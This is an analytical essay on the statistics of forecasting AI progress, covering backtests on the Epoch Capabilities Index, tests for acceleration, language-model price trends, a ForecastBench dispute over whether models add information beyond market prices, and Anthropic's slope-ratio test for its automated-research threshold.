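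Even after a reversal, the largest model often scored no better than the smallest, and on some tasks the best model was close to chance. Performance can also reverse from improving to worsening. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organizers' paper, describes this pattern as model size increased on a task about resisting instructions hidden in a text.

OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend on one of the *Inverse Scaling* tasks, but the paper leaves open whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors. If it doesn't, GPT-4 didn't break the old trend, but that trend was also of little use for predicting how the next model would perform. A forecast about "models" has to cover whatever developers build next, including models outside the old series.

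### A backtest on the Epoch Capabilities Index

A backtest applies a method to old data and compares the result with what happened next. In April 2024, an analyst could have used the most recent ECI records to ask whether a model might score 150 within the next 16 months. GPT-4 had scored 125.8 on 14 March 2023. The next two records were 126.9 on 29 February 2024 and 127.6 on 9 April 2024.

The line through these three scores rises by 1.47 points a year, with a standard error of 0.46. With one degree of freedom the multiplier is 6.31, so the upper confidence bound is 4.36. Reaching 150 by 7 August 2025 required a slope of

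(150 − 127.6) / 1.33 = 16.9 points a year

and the test excludes this easily. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI puts at 150.0.

Adding two more record-setting models makes the wrong conclusion look stronger:

| | Three records | Five records |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (points a year) | 1.47 | 2.65 |
| Upper bound | 4.36 | 5.05 |
| Required slope | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| p | 0.009 | 0.0003 |

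The target of 150 comes from hindsight, but a different target would have made little difference. At 4.36 points a year, the index would have reached about 133 by August 2025, but it passed that level within months, when OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024.

This test is crude because three points can't show whether a line is the right shape. All three are also records, so the problems of best-so-far curves apply. The scores aren't the ones an analyst would have had in 2024, because Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together and new data can shift old scores. GPT-5's score is also uncertain, with an interval from 147.3 to 156.3. But these problems are far too small to explain the fourfold difference between the bound and what followed.

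The start date explains more of it. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while Epoch AI puts the second-longest lead at a little over three months. A series that begins with GPT-4 therefore starts unusually high, like a temperature series that begins in 1998. In a longer record that starts in December 2021, Epoch AI found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It advises caution with the scores from before 2023 because they are very uncertain. An analyst with the longer record would have estimated the past slope much better, but would still have needed to foresee that it would nearly double.

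### Testing whether progress has accelerated

An analyst who looks for the break point that makes an acceleration most visible will nearly always find one. A fairer test is whether a curve with an acceleration predicts new scores better than a straight line does. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

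Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for all other models. A third was a line that could bend once if the better fit justified the extra complexity. The other five accelerate smoothly and range from an almost straight curve to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date.

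The comparison used expanding windows. For ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve's predictions missed later scores. It then added the next score, refitted the curves and repeated the process. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the typical error over the six months after each window. To check whether the best-performing curve depended on a few data points, the researchers also left out single scores, or blocks of days in the daily series, and ranked the curves again. They describe this as an approximate check rather than a formal test.

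There were four versions of the data:

- only models that set a record when they came out
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
- a daily series that carries the current record forward
- a daily series that draws a straight line from each record to the next.

The last version prevents a period with many releases from looking like one of fast progress just because it contributes more points. All four versions led to the same overall conclusions.

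Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. For these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started above the line for other models, and their own line was about two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the results don't establish a precise growth rate.

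A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 scores best. Its problems allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have done little recent training for such conditions. However, the index has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

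The two-line model succeeded partly because of hindsight, since nobody fitting curves in June 2024 could have known that reasoning models would arrive and need their own line. The study provides stronger evidence that the rate changed than that anyone could have predicted the change. The study's predictions reached at most 12 months ahead, so even a curve that predicted accurately offers limited support for a claim about the next three years.

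### How the window can decide the sign

Prices are another measure of AI progress, and their estimated trend can depend heavily on which months an analyst includes. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimated how fast the price of using language models has changed after adjusting for their capability. Without this adjustment, prices can appear unchanged even though buyers get more for their money, because a new model often costs about as much as the weaker one it replaces.

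Zhu regresses the logarithm of price on capability and month. He repeats the regression in a rolling window, such as the latest 13 months, so that the value of capability can change over time. He then joins the last monthly change from each window into one series. He does this for the price per token, the short piece of text by which developers charge, and for the price per completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses.

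The sign of the trend in the price per task depends on the window:

| Method | Months covered | Change a year (logs) | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-month windows | September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | price more than doubles |
| 13-month windows | March to July 2026 | −0.48 | price falls by 38% |
| One regression for all months | April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | price rises by 36% |

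The series cover different months because each one begins only when there is enough data to fill its first window. The 13-month version therefore leaves out the first half of the 7-month version, and the opposite signs may reflect the different months, the method or noise. All three intervals include zero. Zhu also applies token counts per task from July or August 2026 to every earlier month, a weakness that no choice of window can fix.

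In the first version of the paper, Zhu reported that the price per task had stopped falling while the price per token continued to fall. He chose the 7-month window by a rule stated beforehand and disclosed that the 13-month window gave the opposite result. He withdrew the finding in the revised version. Setting a rule in advance prevents an author from choosing the most convenient window, but the result may still change under other reasonable windows.

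The price per token is better measured, and it fell by about 40% a year (0.51 in logs) from January 2025 to July 2026. Starting the record one month later reduces the annual fall to 0.43 in logs. Half of the total fall came in February and September 2025, when newly released models entered the data. In the central estimate, the index fell by 0.81 in logs between January and December 2025, then rose by 0.05 over the first seven months of 2026.

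Extrapolating the 2025 rate would have meant expecting prices to fall by another 40% in those seven months. But the 2025 rate is too imprecise to show that the pace really changed. Zhu concludes that a rate from such a short and uneven record can't support a forecast of later months.

An analyst who wants to show that progress is too slow can use a short window, which is recent but noisy, or a long one, which may average over a change in the process. In the running example, keeping only the latest six quarterly scores would raise the standard error from 1.00 to 2.87. If the slope stayed at 1.5, the upper bound would rise from 3.32 to 7.6. It makes sense to report the bound for every start date that a critic might reasonably prefer, and to say which ones support the conclusion if only some do.

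### How much acceleration the conclusion can withstand

An analyst can't put a confidence level on the persistence assumption, but can calculate how badly it would have to fail. The calculation divides the required slope by the upper confidence bound:

ratio = required slope / upper confidence bound

In the running example this is 4 / 3.32 = 1.2. The conclusion survives if future progress is up to 1.2 times as fast as the fastest past progress that the data allow. (As in the slope test, this takes today's level of 50 as known.)

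The next step is to compare a slope ratio of 1.2 with past accelerations. The slope ratio is the slope after a break point divided by the slope before it, and some proposed safety thresholds also use it. Epoch AI puts the acceleration of ECI in April 2024 at 90%, a slope ratio of 1.9, and that of METR's time horizon in October 2024 at 40%, a slope ratio of 1.4. Comparing two kinds of model gives a higher factor of 2.3, because according to Epoch AI the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

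The running example fails against all three. An acceleration like the one in METR's time horizon would already raise the bound from 3.32 to about 4.6, which is above the required slope. The 12 scores support a statement about the past 2.75 years, but a forecast based on them has to include a reason to expect no such acceleration.

More data would help up to a point. With 24 quarterly scores and the same slope and scatter, the bound would be 2.11 and the ratio 1.9, about equal to the acceleration in ECI. Even with a perfectly known slope of 1.5, the ratio would be only 2.7. Making the conclusion more robust than that would require slower progress, a more distant target or an earlier deadline.

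The ratio check would not have prevented the mistake in the ECI backtest. The ratio there is 3.9 with three records and 3.5 with five, both well above a required margin of 1.9. On the longer record, with growth of about 8 points a year, the ratio would have been at most 2.1, a much clearer warning. A ratio calculated from a few points after a breakthrough is distorted by the choice of window, just as the slope is. The analyst also would not have had the 1.9 figure in April 2024, because the 90% acceleration had not happened yet. A forecast should be able to withstand accelerations at least as large as past ones, and the next one may be larger.

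Economists have developed a similar check for estimating the effect of a policy. They often compare the change in a group subject to the policy with the change in a group that is not. This works if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy, which nobody can observe after it starts. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the assumption of exactly parallel trends with a limit on how far they may diverge.

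Under a relative version of the limit, the trends may diverge from one period to the next by at most M̄ times the largest divergence seen before the policy. Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the policy as after it. They recommend repeating the analysis with larger values to show how strong an assumption the conclusion needs. The largest value at which a finding holds is its breakdown value. *Difference-in-Differences When Parallel Trends Might Be Violated* (2023), a set of notes on Roth's work, explains that a breakdown value of 2 means a significant result holds even if the violations are twice as large as the worst one seen before the policy.

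The ratio of 1.2 is a breakdown value for the running example. Rambachan and Roth take their benchmark from earlier periods of the same data, but the benchmark for the ratio check comes from ECI and METR's time horizon. Twelve scores are too few to provide a benchmark of their own, because the slope of each half would have a standard error of nearly three points a year. With a longer record, the analyst should also look at how much the slope has varied within the series.

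Their other version limits how much the slope may change from one period to the next. If this limit, M, is zero, the trend has to continue in a straight line. In the running example, suppose the past slope was at its upper bound of 3.32 and can increase by M points a year in each of the next three years. The models then gain 3.32 + M points in the first year, 3.32 + 2M in the second and 3.32 + 3M in the third. They reach 62 if

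9.96 + 6M = 12

which gives M = 0.34. An increase of about a third of a point a year, every year, would therefore be enough.

This version is better when the past slope is near zero or negative, as in the inverse scaling tasks. Multiplying a negative slope by 1.9 makes it more negative, so no positive ratio can describe a trend that turns upward.

Neither calculation allows for a jump in level like the one Epoch AI found when reasoning models appeared. At the upper bound, the running example would gain 9.96 points in three years, so a jump of just over two points would be enough to reach the target even if the slope never changed. An analyst can include a jump by subtracting it from the distance to the target before calculating the required slope.

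### The case for extrapolating

These failures are a biased sample, because people write about the trends that broke, and many trends persist. Epoch AI describes the rise in ECI since September 2024 as linear, and the early part of that rise would have produced a good forecast. The first four record-setting reasoning models, released between September 2024 and April 2025, lie around a line that rises by 15.6 points a year. The line reaches 162.5 when extended to 23 April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, released that day, scored 161.3.

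Some of this accuracy was luck, because the 90% interval for the line on that date runs from about 152 to 173. The forecast is also another backtest on scores that Epoch AI estimated later. Still, seven months of data gave an accurate forecast a full year ahead, while the ECI trend from before reasoning models failed within five months. The difference is that developers kept extending the same general approach after September 2024, whereas in the earlier case they were about to introduce a new one.

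A forecaster can therefore judge some trends more likely to last than others. A claim of slow progress is more credible if the forecaster knows what has been driving the slope and can explain why progress will not speed up before the deadline. It is less credible if developers have only recently begun to train for the skill, or have not yet applied a method that has raised scores elsewhere. WeirdML V2 may be such a case, if Epoch AI is right about why it showed no acceleration. The length of the forecast matters too. Epoch AI reports only one large break in ECI, in about four years of data. One break is too few to estimate a rate, but it makes it questionable to assume by default that the next three years will have none.

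Extrapolation also has an advantage over a general impression that progress is slow, because others can check it. An analyst who published the bound of 4.36 in April 2024 would have committed to an ECI of at most about 129.5 by 12 September. o1-mini came out that day with a score seven points higher, so anyone could have seen that the old trend no longer held, almost 11 months before GPT-5.

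## A case on ForecastBench: what language models add to market prices

ForecastBench tests how well language models and people predict real events. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute starts a new round with 500 yes-or-no questions about the future, so no model can have memorized the answers. A program generates half of the questions from data series such as stock prices. The other half are market questions, which come from four platforms where people trade on events or forecast them: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One market question is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

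Each market question has a public forecast, which is the platform's price (or the crowd's estimate, if the platform has no trading). Many models' prompts include this price, usually as it stood ten days before the forecasts are due, and a model can score well by repeating it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched those prices exactly.

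In June 2026, Vaticinus Research released *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a preprint on how much information language models add to market prices and whether that amount is growing. Vaticinus concluded that the models add almost nothing and that two years of model improvements have not changed this. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Vaticinus builds forecasting systems itself.

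### Measuring what a forecast adds

Vaticinus compares two logistic regressions, formulas that turn one or more inputs into a probability. The first predicts each outcome from the price alone. The second uses the price and the model's forecast together. The information added is

ΔLL = (L₂ − L₁) / N

where N is the number of questions and each L is a log-likelihood, the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a regression gives to what actually happened. The unit is the nat. A gain of 0.09 nats means that the second regression gives the actual outcomes about 9% more probability on average. With a gain of 0.001 nats, it gives them 0.1% more.

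A forecaster who copies the market price adds nothing by this measure, but an overconfident one can still add something because the regression estimates how much weight to give the forecast.

The data cover 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, with 370,972 forecasts from 342 combinations of model and prompt. The models added 0.0012 nats on average. In July 2024, the only round with human forecasts, 23 superforecasters added an average of 0.091 nats. Their result is the positive control, since it shows that the measure can rise above zero.

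Vaticinus estimated the models' slope in several ways:

| Method | Slope (nats a year) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every round counts equally (main result) | −0.0040 | −0.0078 to −0.0017 |
| Rounds with more questions count more | −0.0020 | −0.0078 to +0.0002 |
| Five smallest rounds left out | −0.0035 | −0.0079 to −0.0008 |
| By model release date | −0.0012 | −0.0020 to −0.0006 |

Vaticinus then interprets the slopes as an equivalence test. The upper bound of the main result is below zero, so the paper concludes that the data support no movement toward the human level. It adds that even at +0.0002 nats a year, the highest bound in the table, closing the gap of about 0.09 nats would take more than a century. Dividing the gap by that rate gives about 450 years.

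Vaticinus named no target date for closing the gap, so it had no required slope, and +0.0002 is an exclusion bound. Closing the gap in five years would require about 0.018 nats a year, and closing it in ten, 0.009. Both rates are far above every bound in the table, so the missing date matters little, though the bounds themselves are less secure.

### A correction that grows over time

Adding a forecast to the regression always improves its fit to the same data, even if the forecast is random, because the regression fits chance patterns. When the forecast contains no new information, the average gain is about 1/(2N) nats, where N is the number of questions, or 0.002 with 250 questions and 0.0125 with 40. Vaticinus subtracts this amount from every result, which is right in principle.

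But the number of resolved questions per round fell from about 250 in 2024–25 to between 40 and 100 in 2026, so the correction lowers the values for the newest rounds most. The slope is negative only because of this correction. Without it, the slope is +0.0009 nats a year (p = 0.57).

The formula is an approximation for large samples and is least reliable in the small recent rounds. Vaticinus checked it by fitting the regressions on half of the questions and scoring them on the other half, a method that needs no correction. The result was −0.001 nats, close to the corrected value of +0.001. However, the check used the July 2024 round, which had 256 market questions and a correction of only 0.002, so it can't show whether the formula works with 40 questions.

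Even if the correction is right on average, its errors are skewed. When a forecast adds nothing, the gain due to chance is below its average about two thirds of the time and occasionally far above it. Averaging over models removes only part of this skew, because models in the same round often make similar forecasts about the same events. The corrected values for the small recent rounds will therefore fall below zero more often than above it, which tends to tilt the line downward.

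The true amount of information can't be negative, because the regression can give the forecast zero weight. A straight line that averages 0.0012 nats over the 1.8 years of data and never goes below zero can fall by at most 0.0013 nats a year. The main estimate of the trend is three times as steep as that limit, and even its upper bound, −0.0017, is steeper. The upper bound is therefore implausibly low and is not evidence that models are getting worse.

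The width of the main interval implies a standard error of roughly 0.0016. If the true slope were zero, a typical repeat of the study would give an upper bound of about +0.0026 nats a year, and closing the gap at that rate would take about 35 years. The uncorrected data give a similar result. If the p-value of 0.57 comes from an ordinary t test, the upper bound on the uncorrected slope is about +0.0036, and closing the uncorrected gap of 0.104 nats would take 29 years.

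### A target measured once

These calculations treat the superforecasters' level as known, although it was estimated from only 56 questions in one round. When Vaticinus scored the models on the same 56 questions, the superforecasters' advantage was 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true advantage could be about twice the estimate or close to zero.

Uncertainty about the target matters as much as uncertainty about the slope. If the estimated slope were zero, a one-sided 5% test that allowed for both would rule out models closing the gap within about 19 years. At the stricter 2.5% rate, which corresponds to the upper end of a 95% interval, the test would rule out only their closing it within about three years. The estimate of "more than a century" depends on a lucky or overcorrected slope and on a human level that nobody has measured precisely.

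The age of the price may also inflate the human level. In the preprint, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.087, compared with 0.131 for the price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's market scores, used the price on the day the forecasts were due and got 0.083 for the superforecasters and 0.100 for the price. On nearly the same questions, the human advantage falls from 0.044 to 0.017. Vaticinus appears to have used the price from ten days earlier. If so, superforecasters could have gained an advantage by reading ten days of news, which a model without search could not do.

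Vaticinus also cautions that some of the human advantage may come from correcting known biases in market prices, such as overpriced long shots, rather than from real knowledge. Its attempt to separate the two was inconclusive.

The slope also applies only to the benchmark's standard set of models, which the institute runs with fixed prompts. Outside teams submit systems that search the web, use tools or combine several models. These added 0.0040 nats on average, more than three times as much as the standard set (p = 0.04), but the average drops to about zero if their best round is excluded. Vaticinus offers the hypothesis that information may come from research rather than from larger models.

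The data still make it unlikely that the standard models will match superforecasters on this measure within a few years, with or without the correction. This assumes that the past slope will continue.

### The institute's projections

The Forecasting Research Institute's own trend on the same benchmark goes the other way. It uses Brier scores, which it adjusts for the difficulty of the questions so that it can compare forecasters who answered different ones. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model, 0.101. The best scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the authors extended the line to the date of parity. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, updated the projection in January 2026. The table compares both projections with later results:

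| Questions | Parity date projected in October 2025 (95% interval) | Projected in January 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | November 2026 | No significant difference reported in July 2026 |
| Dataset | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | June 2026 | AI matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | August 2026 | An AI system ranked higher in July 2026 |

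The results came close to the projected dates, although the projection for market questions had an interval of almost four years and moved by five months between the two posts. The trend line behind that projection also partly reflected models copying the market price. Scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year on the leaderboard where models were given the price, and by 0.036 a year on the leaderboard where they were not.

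The July results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It writes search queries, retrieves recent information and combines forecasts from several models. According to the January post, an earlier version also compared its forecast with the market price and let a model revise the forecast if the two differed widely.

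### Why both results can hold

A forecast can earn a good Brier score even if it contains no new information. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the market price is 0.70. A weak model without access to the price forecasts 50%, for an expected Brier score of 0.25. A better model forecasts 70%, which lowers the expected score to 0.21, but someone who already has the price learns nothing from it. Models can therefore improve for years on the institute's measure while staying at zero on Vaticinus's.

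Giving models the price has the same effect. Vaticinus compared runs of 17 base models with and without the price in the prompt. The price improved the Brier score for every model, typically by 0.033, but the information the models added to the price was close to zero either way. Dominus found that the institute's own models scored below the price even when they were given it. On the institute's 0–100 scale, where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

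The two results also describe different systems. The preprint's slope is for an average over standard models, while the parity report is about the best system anyone has submitted. If Cassi's system does have better Brier scores than the market price, it almost certainly adds information to the price. The flat trend would then be correct for the standard models but a poor guide to when AI systems would match superforecasters, because a different kind of system would have matched them first.

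Some evidence of this comes from outside ForecastBench. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The article also reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch had earned 6% on $100,000 since June by betting where its AI disagreed with prices on Kalshi, a prediction market, and that a developer at another company, Preseen, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Steady profits would require information that the price lacks. But successful bettors are more likely to make the news, so these two cases can't show how often such systems beat the market.

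### "Statistically indistinguishable"

The Forecasting Research Institute called several systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, a one-sided test with equal accuracy as the null hypothesis gave a p-value of 0.41 on the overall leaderboard. This result fails to reject equal accuracy but does not demonstrate it. By the same standard, xAI's submissions (p = 0.16 and 0.15) and Google DeepMind's (p = 0.14) were also indistinguishable from superforecasters.

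For market questions, Dominus published figures from August 2026 that allow an approximate bound on how much worse Cassi's system could be. Each score is the forecaster's Brier score minus that of the price on the due date, so a negative score beats the price:

| Forecaster | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

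Cassi's system is ahead by 0.0047. Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.0089 and 0.0086. The two forecasters answered different questions, so their errors should be nearly independent, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.0089² + 0.0086²) = 0.0124

The upper confidence bound on Cassi's shortfall is then −0.0047 + 1.645 × 0.0124, or about 0.016. The superforecasters' advantage over the price is 0.0173. The data are therefore consistent with Cassi's system being slightly better than the superforecasters, but also with it falling short of them by about nine tenths of that advantage.

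Drug trials often require a new treatment to keep at least half of the established drug's effect. That standard would set the margin here at about 0.0087, and the test would fail with a p-value of 0.14. More AI forecasts alone could not change this, because even if Cassi's score were known exactly, the uncertainty in the human score would leave the bound at 0.0095, above the margin.

Selection makes the true bound looser still. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the price only in uncorrected tests (p = 0.004 and 0.017). Dominus defends these two tests by arguing that other people had already singled out both forecasters. This defense is good for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, because the institute singled out Cassi's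 system for leading the leaderboard, and many of the forecasts behind that ranking probably also count in Dominus's test.

The Forecasting Research Institute qualified its phrase, writing that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Others have dropped this qualification. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was stating as fact that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions.

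### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed fixed

In March 2026, the institute began publishing scores as a Brier Index, on the 0–100 scale. For market questions, Dominus reconstructs it as

index = 100 × (1 − √(C + adjusted score))

where the adjusted score is the difference from the price, as in the table above, and C is the average Brier score of the price over all resolved market questions. C changes as more questions resolve. Between April and August 2026 it rose by 37%, from 0.056 to 0.077, because events surprised the markets more often.

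The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and have not changed them. Their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173, but their index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August. An analyst who fitted a line to the published index would wrongly conclude that they were getting worse by about 14 points a year.

The shift can also reverse a comparison. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* cited the superforecasters' lead on market questions, 80.3 against 75.8 for the nearest AI. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6, which was one point above the superforecasters on the August scale but almost four points below their April score. With April's value of C, the same Cassi forecasts would have scored about 81.5.

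The adjusted score avoids the problem and is the better choice for a trend test. Dominus also recommends marking the leaderboard with the score a forecaster would get by submitting the price from the prompt, which was 70.9 in August. Of the 273 entries, 204 scored no higher.

### The superforecasters of 2024

In *Not So Fast*, its reply to the parity report, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from one set of forecasts in 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and had little chance to update, although teams beat individuals in earlier research. Good Judgment also says that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, seem to be dataset questions in effect.

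The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but most of these objections concern what the human score represents and hold regardless of who makes them. Matching individuals who forecast once is easier than matching a team that revises its forecasts. A fixed human score is still a legitimate target, as long as the comparison across different questions is sound. The adjustment assumes that forecasters' advantage over the price doesn't depend on which questions they got. Dominus found that the average forecaster's advantage does depend on the questions, since prices near 50% are easier to beat. However, correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions moved their score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. This correction can't show whether markets have become harder to beat since 2024. The institute also warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time.

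Good Judgment also complains that the July report ignored copying, and cites a Financial Times test on interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. An AI system did as well as the market in that test, but its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters had reportedly done better. In September 2025 they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. They were right, but one event that market prices also implied was very likely is weak evidence of who forecasts better.

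Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question (two-sided p = 0.935). The test again fails to reject the hypothesis of no difference, but the bound is more informative here. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the upper bound on the professionals' lead is about 5.5 points. This rules out a lead as large as the 20 points they had in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus did not set a margin for judging whether a lead of five points would matter. The four best individual forecasters were all still human.

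The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published results by early December. If the scores of Cassi's system and the superforecasters stayed the same, both would need about 2.3 times as many resolved market questions to show that the system keeps at least half of the human advantage, which for the superforecasters is about 130 questions instead of 57.

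## Capability thresholds defined by a rate of progress

Several AI companies have promised extra precautions if AI begins to speed up its own development. They define this threshold partly by how fast capabilities are rising compared with an earlier rate. A company that says the threshold has not been crossed is therefore claiming that the slope of the capability trend is small enough. This claim requires the same kind of evidence as a claim that models will miss a target.

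### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sets its capability thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy. A model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the April 2026 wording of the acceleration condition. For the condition to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect twice the rate of progress that it would expect without significant AI contributions, and it must be plausible that automation is substantially responsible.

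Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' output, because progress also depends on computing power and extra research effort has diminishing returns.

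### The slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced a measurement of the pace of progress. The measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called the Anthropic ECI or AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Its scores are not directly comparable to Epoch AI's.

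Anthropic takes the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model and drops every model that did not beat all its predecessors. It then picks one of the remaining models as a break point, fits a line that can bend there, and calculates the slope ratio (the later slope divided by the earlier one). It repeated this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3:

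| Break at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The choice of break hardly affects the earlier slope, but the later slope is based on very little data. With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it, and 61 days separate the two. An error of two points in Mythos Preview's score would change the later slope by 12 points a year and the ratio by about 0.8. Errors of that size are likely because, as Anthropic notes, few of its benchmarks are hard enough to place the model precisely.

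The published error bars are probably too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the scores. These samples overlap heavily, so a simple average would vary only about half as much across them as it would across fresh sets of benchmarks. The real intervals may therefore be closer to twice as wide.

Anthropic also tried removing groups of benchmarks and models, and recalculated the index at each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. It describes the ratio as relatively stable when those groups are removed, but writes in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. Neither check produces a standard error for the ratio.

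### A jump or a steeper line

Later models help show whether Mythos Preview began a faster trend. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 card fits a line with a slope of 13.6 points a year to the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above this line, and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above.

| Model | Card | AECI (95% interval) | Position relative to the earlier trend |
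|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 155.5 | On it |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 (158.0 to 167.3) | Above it |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | Above it |

Anthropic refits the index with every card, so these scores come from different versions of it. Mythos Preview scored about 161 in April and, according to R&D World, 158.3 in the May card. Opus 5's score fell from 162.1 in July to 160.7 in September. Anthropic notes that these shifts are well within its error bars, but they are large compared with a few months of progress, so a trend has to use scores from a single refit.

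In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was the first model in the Opus line to score above the earlier trend. It called the picture inconclusive and did not interpret the score as a further change of slope. Anthropic also excluded Opus 5 from the slope ratio as a non-frontier model, although the model's score was nominally the highest so far. Including it would probably have lowered the ratio, because it scored only 0.8 points more than Mythos 5, which was released about six weeks earlier.

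Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, suggests that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump in capability, and that progress then continued from that higher level at its earlier pace.

A slope ratio is bad at distinguishing these two possibilities. Suppose Mythos Preview added a jump of 5.8 points and the underlying slope stayed at 13.6. The average slope since Opus 4.6 would have been 3.6 times the old one after 61 days. As the jump was averaged over more time, the ratio would have fallen below 2 after about five months and reached 1.7 by 1 September. A ratio calculated right after a jump can therefore indicate that the slope has doubled when the underlying slope has not changed.

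The scores after the jump fit Anthropic's reading, but they cover too short a period to rule out a steeper line. On the September version of the index, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points more than Mythos 5, which came out 12 weeks earlier, a rate of 11 points a year. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the published intervals imply a standard error of nearly 16 points a year for that rate. The upper confidence bound is then about 37 points a year, which is more than twice the old slope (27). The errors are probably correlated because the two models share many benchmarks, and this would lower the bound. However, the overlap between Anthropic's benchmark samples should raise it.

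### Testing for a doubling

Suppose a developer has a longer record with these results:

| Part of the record | Slope (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 14 | 1.5 |
| After the break | 20 | 5 |

The slope ratio is 20 / 14 = 1.43. To test whether the pace has doubled, it is easier to avoid the division and ask whether the later slope is below twice the earlier one:

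20 − 2 × 14 = −8

Doubling a slope also doubles its standard error, so the standard error of this difference is

√(5² + (2 × 1.5)²) = 5.8

The test statistic is −8 / 5.8 = −1.37 and p is about 0.085, so the data do not exclude a doubling at a 5% error rate.

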